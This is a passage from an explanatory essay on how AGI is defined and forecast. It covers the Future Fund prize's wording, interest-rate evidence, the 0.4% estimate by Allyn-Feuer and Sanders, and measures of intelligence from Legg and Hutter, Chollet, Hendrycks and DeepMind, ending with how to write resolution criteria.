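Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, and *σ* measures how much they care about keeping their spending steady over time. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and would rather borrow and spend now, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, which pushes rates up too.

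With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. But at the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%, and in late 2021 the British government sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets are badly wrong, in which case investors who recognize the error could make a lot of money.

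The argument suits Beckstead's definition because both ways AI could meet it would raise interest rates. AI that makes the world rich raises *g*, and AI that threatens to kill everyone raises *ρ*. The evidence is better for the first effect than for the second. Chow and colleagues plot real interest rates against later growth in four countries and find that the two tend to rise together, though they call this eyeballing and ran no formal tests. They found almost no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so they turned to studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

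An investor who expects AI to make everyone either dead or enormously rich gains little from a bet that pays out when that happens, and may prefer to spend the money now. If the few investors who expect transformative AI reason like this, they may not move market prices much. Chow and colleagues consider their argument the best outside evidence on when AI will arrive, but present it as one of several models a forecaster should use.

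Political evidence is relevant too. According to one reader's summary, Trevor Klee argued that Beckstead's 20% should fall below 2% because an alarming incident or military involvement would probably stop the technology first. His argument may be wrong, but it bears on whether AI will transform the world by 2043, and much less on whether a program in a laboratory could do so.

### The missing size of the transformation

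The fund told entrants to make "whatever assumptions seem right to them" about how large a transformation would follow if AI could replace all human labour. This let entrants use their own judgment on a question economists disagree about, but it left *F* without a value.

One entrant might expect full replacement to raise growth to 30% a year, while another expects 6%. Both views have some support. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy wrote a report on whether AI could bring "explosive growth", which he defined as at least 30% a year. In the Future Fund discussion, a commenter called nostalgebraist quoted two economists' reviews of the report. Dietrich Vollrath put the probability of such growth at about zero, partly because he expected demand to hold growth back, and Ben Jones considered it very unlikely.

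Suppose next that in 2043 AI does most office work, people still do most manual work, and the world economy is growing by 8% a year. The second entrant must say that AGI has arrived and the first that it hasn't, even if both gave it a 20% chance in 2022. Oddly, the entrant who expects less from automation applies the easier test, because it requires a smaller transformation.

Low interest rates are also strong evidence against the first forecast, but they barely help distinguish the second from business as usual. If investors give a 20% chance to the transformation and an 80% chance to ordinary growth of 2%, average expected growth for the first entrant is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. The Ramsey rule with the values above then gives a real interest rate of 8.6%. For the second entrant, expected growth is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%, which gives a rate of 3.8%. (An economist would also adjust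 for risk.) Without any transformation, the rate would be 3%.

The missing value doesn't matter in some futures. If AI does every job for $25 an hour, and employers use it, then *T* equals *F* whatever *F* is. If AI in 2043 is still a modest aid to office workers, it falls short on anyone's assumptions. The two entrants disagree only about the futures in between, as people might about borderline cases of baldness, but those futures cover a great deal of what could happen.

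### Developed, but not yet in use

Another difficulty is the word "developed". Suppose that in December 2042 a company finishes a program that can do any job for $10 an hour. Its customers need several years to rebuild their offices and factories around it, and regulators want to review it first, so on 1 January 2043 the world has hardly changed. The company has developed AGI in the ordinary sense of the word, but it seems not to have done so under Beckstead's definition, because the AI does not yet power a transformation of any size.

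A funder might reasonably want to know when AGI will be built or when it will change the economy, which could be years later. The first date matters to a funder that hopes to influence how the technology works, and the second to one that plans to help unemployed workers. A commenter, Noah Scales, asked the fund whether it cared about the first AGI, AGI becoming common or cheap, or simply automation replacing most jobs, three events that could easily happen in different decades.

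A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a later essay on the same forum, doubts that effects are easier to recognise than abilities. The essay proposed several milestones, including the point at which half of all people are permanently unemployable. The commenter asks how anyone would tell this apart from people merely being out of work, and expects arguments about such milestones to go on for years, as they have about AGI.

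### Vague questions and precise answers

Some readers thought that the prize should not have used probabilities at all. In the comments on the announcement, Guy Raveh reported a complaint he had seen elsewhere online that it was nonsensical to put a number, such as the 15% for catastrophe given AGI, on events that were "(necessarily) poorly defined" and far too uncertain. Another commenter, Morpheus, couldn't see which futures would still be ambiguous in hindsight. Raveh replied that people would recognise some things as AGI immediately but would argue about others that were still worrying. Similarly, extinction would be unmistakable, but people might wrongly think that a dictatorship was eternal. Morpheus thought that even these cases would be clear in hindsight.

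Morpheus is right about the extremes, and Raveh is right that there are cases in between, but the word "necessarily" is too strong. Beckstead gave a fairly clear ruling when finnhambly asked about the virus, and he could have given others. But he gave this one more than five weeks into a three-month contest, and only because finnhambly asked.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser made a more careful version of the complaint when they reviewed another report by Davidson, which Beckstead had relied on. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) estimates the chance of AGI from very little information, mainly how long people have been trying and how often comparable technologies have succeeded. It treats AI research as a series of trials, such as one for each year, each of which either produces AGI or fails. Hájek and Strasser wrote that the final figure, 7.3%, "belies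 the vagueness of the question", and they pointed in particular to the decimal place. They also objected to the report's vague inputs and arbitrary choices.

They suggested that Davidson give either a wider range or an imprecise probability. A range might mean that any exact number between 5% and 35% is reasonable and each person may pick one, whereas an imprecise probability means that the evidence doesn't support any exact number, so nobody should have one. In betting, someone with a credence of exactly 20% will buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens for 19 cents, and sell it for 21. Someone with an imprecise credence of 5% to 35% will buy it for less than 5 cents, sell it for more than 35, and may refuse every price in between. If Hájek and Strasser are right, Beckstead should not have been able to name fair betting odds for AGI.

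When nostalgebraist quoted the review, Davidson replied that it criticised the precision of his number without saying that the number was too high or too low. This is a fair defence of the number as a guide to action, because a foundation has to divide its budget somehow, and any division implicitly favours some probabilities over others. But his reply doesn't answer the objection about vagueness, because a foundation that acts on the number should still know what event it is the probability of.

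Beckstead himself used an AGI forecast from Davidson's report as a starting point for the probability of a worldwide transformation, which is a different event. He cited the report's central estimate as 8% by 2036. Davidson defines AGI as a computer program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The program doesn't need to control a robot or to have changed anything. Beckstead also consulted a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, on how much computing power AGI would need. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess as 18% by 2036. Beckstead said that he was blending several intuitive models, but he was also combining forecasts of different events.

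### Open Philanthropy's new wording

Open Philanthropy took over the idea after FTX collapsed, partly so that the work people had already begun would not be wasted. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 10 March 2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes and kept two of the old questions, on the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 and the risk of catastrophe if AGI comes by 2070. The judges would base a third of each entry's score on how well it clarified the underlying concepts, so the organisers clearly thought the concepts needed clarifying.

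They redefined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what a human would cost, or less. This bases the definition on abilities again, instead of effects. A program can meet the new definition before it changes anybody's life, which resolves the case of the company that finishes its work in December 2042. The new definition also removes the need to estimate *F*. The word "strategically" adds tasks that matter for power, such as planning a war, even if nobody pays much for them in the market.

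Several words in the new version are as vague as the ones they replaced. The organisers didn't say how many tasks are "nearly all", whether to count tasks by number or by what people pay for them, or how quick "quickly" is. They admitted that AGI is "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely" and said they were really interested in the threat that advanced AI might pose to humanity's existence, so they also welcomed entries about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA. Entrants could still choose which event to forecast, now with the organisers' explicit permission.

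The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). Some judges may have expected faster progress than others, and some may have had an easier test for AGI in mind. The published range doesn't show how much of the spread comes from each of these differences.

### A forecast of 0.4%

One entry shows how much can depend on the definition. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer who had done well in several forecasting competitions, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They read the new wording as strictly as they could, taking it to require that the systems already exist and be in use at scale by 2043.

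They reasoned that the organisers cared about threats to humanity's existence, which they divided into two kinds. In the first, a superintelligent machine does one extraordinary thing, such as designing a virus that kills everyone. It only has to do this once, so its hourly cost and its ability to do ordinary work, such as driving a lorry, don't matter. In the second, machines take over a huge amount of ordinary work. They argued that a definition that mentions ordinary tasks and human costs must be about the second kind, which requires large numbers of machines at work. The inference is ingenious, but it doesn't fit well with the organisers' wording, which was about what AI "can" learn to do.

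On this reading, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders exclude machines that take too much computing power to run, even if those machines are as intelligent as humans, advise governments, write best-selling books and publish well-cited scientific papers. They also exclude robots that can do most human labour but cost more than low-paid workers. They took "roughly human cost" to mean $25 an hour, including the robot and a share of the cost of training. They deliberately set this figure high, above what 90% of people earn, so that their case would not depend on small disagreements about price.

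They then listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all ten happen.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
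| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively increase production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

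The cost step lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, and thought AGI might need up to ten thousand times more or less than that. They thought computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by a factor of at most about 100 within 15 years. Combining these uncertainties, they gave this step a 16% probability.

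They knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, so they asked whether they had overlooked other routes to the same result. They believed they had not, because they had kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of technology. But whether a step is necessary also depends on the definition of AGI. Robots are necessary if AI must do nearly all valuable tasks, since many of those are physical, but they may not be necessary for Beckstead's "comparably profound transformation". AI might bring that about by automating scientific research while people still did physical work.

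If the definition required only AI that can do nearly all *cognitive* tasks, at any price, the robot and cost steps would drop out. Dividing by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.16, raises the product from 0.4% to about 4.2%, roughly ten times as much, without changing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for algorithms, chips or wars. Dropping only the robot step would give 0.67%, and dropping only the cost step would give 2.5%.

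This is an illustration, not a new estimate, because the steps depend on one another. The 46% for chips and power assumes that AI is already cheap to run, and expensive AI would need far more chips to do the same work. But AGI can exist without being used at scale, so someone who only wants to know whether it will exist can drop the chips and power step too, which brings the product to 9%. The last five steps may not belong either, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI itself to provoke much of the regulation and some of the wars, and these can't prevent an invention that has already happened. With only the first two steps, the probability is 24%, a little higher than Beckstead's 20%.

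Under the Future Fund's rules, the pair would have earned $1.5 million for persuading Beckstead to accept 0.4%, and $500,000 for persuading him to accept 4.2%. A figure of 24% would have been too close to his own to reach either threshold.

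## Defining intelligence as something that can be measured

A company that wants to know whether its new model is more intelligent than its last one needs an answer before their economic effects are known. Many researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence as a property of the system itself, which someone could measure as soon as the system exists. A forecaster needs such a definition to provide a scale for rating machines and a point on that scale that would count as AGI.

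### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked out a mathematical definition of intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a maze or a game of chess.

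Nobody can explain a task to a rat, but a psychologist can give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter treat all agents this way. After each action the environment sends back a number, the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent.
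- *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
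- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

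*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining it. The argument for using Occam's razor does seem to have a gap. A preference for simple explanations may help an agent guess which environment it is in, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more.

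To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments. The first is an alternation game, in which the agent earns reward by pressing a different button from the one it pressed last time. The second is chess. The third is a lock that gives the full reward to an agent that enters one very long code on its first attempt, and nothing to any other agent. The three agents are a learner that picks up simple patterns and plays mediocre chess, a computer that can only play chess, and a music box whose only tune happens to be the code for the lock.

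| | Alternation | Chess | Lock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | 1 bit | 4 bits | 7 bits | |
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/128 | |
| Learner's reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Chess computer's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Music box's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.008 |

The learner's score is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.425. The chess computer does badly for the reason Legg and Hutter give for Deep Blue, IBM's champion machine. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue earned almost nothing at other tasks. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

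### A different reference machine

The lengths in the table depend on the reference machine. Suppose another reference machine has the rules of chess built into its hardware, so that one bit is enough to start a game of chess, while the alternation game takes four bits. The chess computer's score rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to 0.25, which reverses the order of the top two agents even though neither has changed.

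Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem can be as bad as possible. They use a version of the weights that counts every program for an environment instead of only the shortest, so one environment can take nearly all the weight. In one of their examples, it takes 99.9% and the rest share what remains. If the lock has that position in the toy case, and the old weights shrink to a thousandth of their size, the scores become:

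| Agent | Original machine | Chess built in | Lock has 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.425 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| Chess computer | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.00006 |
| Music box | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.999 |

For any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even an agent that does nothing can be rated almost perfectly intelligent. An agent that is the best possible on one reference machine can also score almost zero on another, where other agents score almost 1. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped to invent it.

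Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. Even a small number of bits, however, makes a large difference to the weights. Ten bits change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and by Leike and Hutter's figures, a badly biased machine needs about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

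They also expected that switching from one *simple* reference machine to another would matter little for highly intelligent agents. The 2015 proofs don't refute this, because they use machines that Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. But someone would have to say which machines are natural, and the one serious attempt that Leike and Hutter describe failed. Requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on another machine only moves the choice to that other machine.

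No program can compute *K* exactly, so people can only estimate the score, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by pointing out that mathematicians have a perfectly good definition of a random sequence, even though no test can prove that a sequence is random. That is reasonable for a theory, but a forecast also needs a point on the scale, and they don't offer one. They don't know where people would score on it. Much of the human brain handles information from the human senses, so they call it "quite specialised" and suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning programs. A forecast that machines will exceed human universal intelligence by 2043 could therefore already have come true without anyone knowing.

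### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

To Legg and Hutter, it doesn't matter how an agent gets its results. They considered Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which answers every question from a huge store of ready-made replies, and said it would be intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks a measure of intelligence should consider how a system became able to do a task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like by building in knowledge or giving it unlimited practice. Skill at a task therefore shows very little about intelligence unless we also know how much knowledge and practice the system was given.

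He explains why people find this hard to accept. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that would have let them learn many other things. Chess skill is therefore fair evidence of intelligence in people. But a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, in which case the skill is evidence of their intelligence. AI researchers often complain that as soon as a machine can do something, critics say it isn't really thinking. Turing thought critics reacted this way because they were no longer surprised. Chollet thinks they have noticed a real difference between the program and the intelligence that produced it.

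In outline, and leaving out some refinements, he defines a system's intelligence over a range of tasks as the average of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the test situations have less in common with those the system has met before. Chollet expresses these quantities with the same theory of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter use. For example, suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game. Both began with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge, but one needed another 1,000 bits of experience and the other needed 999,000. The totals are 2,000 and 1,000,000 bits, so on this game the quick learner is 500 times as intelligent.

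Block's machine scores badly on this definition because everything it can do was stored in it from the start. Joscha Bach makes much the same point when he complains that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't need to take in the whole internet. Two respectable definitions can therefore rate the same machine very differently. If a future model does all the world's office work after training on everything ever written, Legg and Hutter would rate it highly, while Chollet's rating would depend on how much of that work resembled its training.

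Legg and Hutter rejected efficiency in general as part of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their example is about brain size, but Chollet is mainly concerned with how much experience a learner needs. A rat that needed a thousand lifetimes of lessons to learn what a child learns in a week would seem less intelligent than the child, and Legg and Hutter's own measure gives some credit for learning quickly from data. A character in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes a sensible middle position, doubting that our broad idea of intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently but finding it hard to deny that doing so is a sign of intelligence.

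Chollet's ratio can rank systems, but it doesn't provide a dividing line either. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) draws this conclusion explicitly and treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. A forecaster could draw a line at the efficiency of a typical adult, but would have to estimate how much useful knowledge people get from evolution and language models get from training data. Chollet tried to avoid this problem with ARC, a set of abstract puzzles he designed to need only the basic knowledge he thinks people are born with. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version, but these scores still measure skill, and what they show about intelligence depends on how the developers prepared for the puzzles.

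### The general factor in human tests

Psychologists have been measuring intelligence for more than a century, and their tests have a human scale. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced the first one in 1905 to find out which French schoolchildren needed help. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman had reported that people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others that seemed to have little to do with it. For instance, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at picturing how a shape would look from behind.

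Spearman proposed that all these results partly reflect a single general factor, *g*. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person's score on a test is

score = *λg* + *s*

where *g* belongs to the person and is the same for every test, *λ* shows how strongly the test depends on it, and *s* covers everything else, including luck and any special talent for that test. In the theory that most test designers now follow, named Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, *g* stands at the top of a hierarchy. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning and short-term memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises it.

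The factor *g* describes how people differ. It comes from correlations within a human population, which need not hold among machines. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mental work too, but a pocket calculator isn't. Human brains share the same general design, and nobody can give one arithmetic and nothing else, as programmers routinely do with machines. Legg and Hutter pointed out that a machine could combine separate programs for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies, and get a respectable IQ score while being "next to useless" at anything else. Chollet mentions a real case from the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Its programmer had in effect solved the puzzles himself and written down the method.

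Language models may have a general factor of their own. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that the abilities of various AI systems rise together with the amount of computation used to train them. A model that is better at law is therefore probably better at chemistry too. This is useful for forecasting language models, but it applies to systems that developers build in similar ways from similar data. The correlation would be weaker if the sample included calculators and chess programs.

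A general factor also wouldn't show where general intelligence begins. If everyone's score on every test rose by 20 points, the correlations between tests, from which the factor is derived, would not change. IQ has the same limitation because it measures how a person compares with others in their group, with the average set at 100.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the well-known AI critic Gary Marcus, use the list of human abilities without relying on *g*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt human tests in ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and count 100% as AGI.

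| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for long-term storage come from tests such as remembering what the user said yesterday about a draft of a novel. People do this easily, but GPT-5 can't do it at all, despite its exceptional mathematical ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged".

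Weighting the domains equally affects the totals a good deal. A forecaster interested in office work might give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and divide the last 20% among the other six domains. GPT-5 then scores 20 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7) = 72 points for the first four and 7 for the rest, or 79%. Chollet thinks that tests of machine intelligence should leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. Without knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-5 scores 28 points out of 70, or 40%.

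Researchers also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the theory's six physical and sensory domains, which include touch and movement, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the marks for generality to sensorimotor abilities, on the ground that having a body is central to human thought. If GPT-5 were scored this way and got nothing for the physical half, its total would be 28.5%.

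| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as published | 27% | 57% |
| 80% for knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning | 39% | 79% |
| Without knowledge, language and mathematics | 13% | 40% |
| Half for physical abilities | 13.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4's score with the office-work weights is nearly the same as GPT-5's score with the acquired abilities excluded. A forecast that "AI will reach 80% by 2028" therefore means little unless the forecaster gives the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

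GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in most, so it scores higher overall however the domains are weighted. A system that earns full marks in all ten domains also scores 100% under any weighting, so a forecaster who predicts a score of 100% doesn't need to settle the argument about weights. This is an advantage over universal intelligence.

But 100% is an odd place to set the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, not just someone with a college degree. The tests include calculus, art history, musical rhythm and drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse. The mouse test is worth 1%, the same as planning. Most graduates would lose marks somewhere, and a deaf mathematician would lose most of the 10% for hearing, but nobody would conclude that these people lack general intelligence. Like the survey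 definition that requires machines to be better at *every* task, a threshold of 100% makes the date of AGI depend on whatever machines learn last, even if that skill hardly matters.

The grading also leaves room for disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they deliberately don't fix a set of questions. They do this with good reason, because developers train their models on published tests, and leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. But without fixed questions, different people can arrive at different scores for the same model. Aguilera Briones observes that although the theory of human abilities is fixed, whoever applies it to machines still has to decide how to adapt the tests and under what conditions to examine memory.

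Suppose a model keeps notes in a file and consults them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a "contortion", which means using a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They say the same of models that look up facts because they can't recall them reliably. A more lenient grader might accept the notes as memory because people also rely on written records. If that grader gave full marks for storage, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 67% without any change to the model.

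In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues forecast that a score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year". This forecast is far better than most about AGI because it has a threshold and a deadline, but it does not give a probability or name someone whose grading would be final.

### Separate scales for breadth and performance

A single total hides the difference between a machine that is fairly good at everything and one that is brilliant at half of the tasks and hopeless at the rest. In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed keeping these apart in *Levels of AGI*. A system is either narrow or general, and separately has a level of performance:

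| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | at least the median of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the top of its column for narrow systems, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the bottom of its column for general ones. People who disagree about what "AGI" means can then describe the same system in the same way. One forecaster may use "AGI" to mean the "Emerging" level and another the "Expert" level, and naming the level makes the difference clear.

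The comparison with *skilled* adults matters because most adults can't translate Finnish, for example. A machine could match the median adult without translating anything, but matching the median Finnish translator would be an achievement.

The breadth scale is much less exact than the performance scale. A machine might reach the 95th percentile on 60 out of 100 tasks and the 30th percentile on the other 40. If a general system must reach the median on most tasks, this machine would be Competent AGI and would also qualify as Expert. If it must reach the median on 90 of the tasks, the machine wouldn't be Competent. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must master, so a forecaster who writes "Competent AGI by 2030" has to specify both.

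### Whether "general" refers to anything

All these proposals assume that some systems are more general than others. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because even human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

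Counting the possible tasks supports him. A task that gives ten yes-or-no facts and requires a yes-or-no answer has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of facts. Each combination could have either answer, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different tasks of this kind. People are good at only a tiny fraction of these tasks, because in almost all of them the answers follow no pattern and a person could only memorize the answers.

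In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that any real system has to specialise to some extent, but that the human brain is extremely general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He accepted that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems, so "general" was the wrong word for human intelligence.

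LeCun's premise that human intelligence is specialised does limited damage to the concept of general intelligence, because people who define the concept had accepted the premise long before. Legg and Hutter suspected in 2007 that the brain was specialised. Chollet uses "generality" for the ability to handle new tasks within the range of human experience, and says that this is general only in a limited sense. The word can still make a useful distinction, just as "general practitioner" distinguishes a doctor from a heart surgeon even though general practitioners don't treat every disease or every species.

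In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) states the objection mathematically. He argues that any claim that a system is an AGI must specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. A system's generality is then its average score over that mix of tasks. Without these details, he writes, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". He applies the same rule to people, noting that their abilities suit their surroundings and that machines easily beat them at long arithmetic.

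A result in Leike and Hutter's paper supports this. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 under any weights because it does at least as well in all ten domains. The paper proves that no agent has this kind of advantage over another across all the environments a computer could simulate. For every agent, there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else, as the lock did for the music box. One agent can therefore be better all round only on a limited list of tasks.

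Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into something that isn't one. This is a limited problem for forecasters, because the yes-or-no verdict is fragile only near the threshold, and the score itself barely changes. Suppose that the pass mark is an average of 95% and a system scores exactly that. Replacing one task in a thousand with a task that the system fails may lower its average to 94.9%, which is below the pass mark. But replacing a thousandth of the tasks can never move the average by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

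He also showed that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. But forecasters don't need a perfect test. A driving test can't prove that somebody will cope with every road, and people still make sensible predictions about who will pass.

A measure of intelligence can be meaningful even if it depends on which tasks we choose and how we weight them. A train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we choose the platform, anyone can predict the speed and check the prediction. Similarly, "an AI will reach the median of skilled adults on 90 of these 100 tasks by 2030" has a definite meaning, and people who disagree about what intelligence is can still bet on it. They can also forecast each domain separately, which avoids having to decide how to weight the domains.

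Nobody has shown that any of these scales has a natural threshold, a point where something changes abruptly, as water does at its boiling point. The median adult, the 90th percentile and full marks in ten domains are more like the voting age, which a country can apply precisely even though nothing special happens to people on their eighteenth birthday.

If the Future Fund had assigned its 20% probability to a machine earning full marks in all ten domains by 2043, readers would have understood much more clearly what it expected machines to be able to do. But the Fund would not have learned what those machines would do to the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that make human labour obsolete. A machine could transform the world but miss full marks because it lacks a sense of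 rhythm, and a machine with full marks could be too expensive for anyone to employ.

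## Writing criteria that settle a forecast

A forecaster who has picked a definition still needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the forecast came true. Good criteria are ones a stranger could apply years later.

### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named the field of decision analysis, taught a check for such questions called the clarity test. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but refuses to make judgement calls, could answer it without asking what it means. "Will Madrid be hot tomorrow?" fails because, even knowing the temperature of every street, she would have to ask what counts as hot. It would pass if reworded as "Will the weather station at Madrid airport record 35°C or more tomorrow?"

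Now ask her whether somebody will develop AGI by 2043. She can see every machine that will exist, what it can do and who uses it, but she still has to ask:

- Which abilities or effects make a system an AGI?
- Must one system have them all, or can several share the work?
- Does the date count from the day a laboratory finishes the system, the day the public hears of it or the day firms put it to use?
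- Is there a limit on cost?
- Does "by 2043" include the year 2043?

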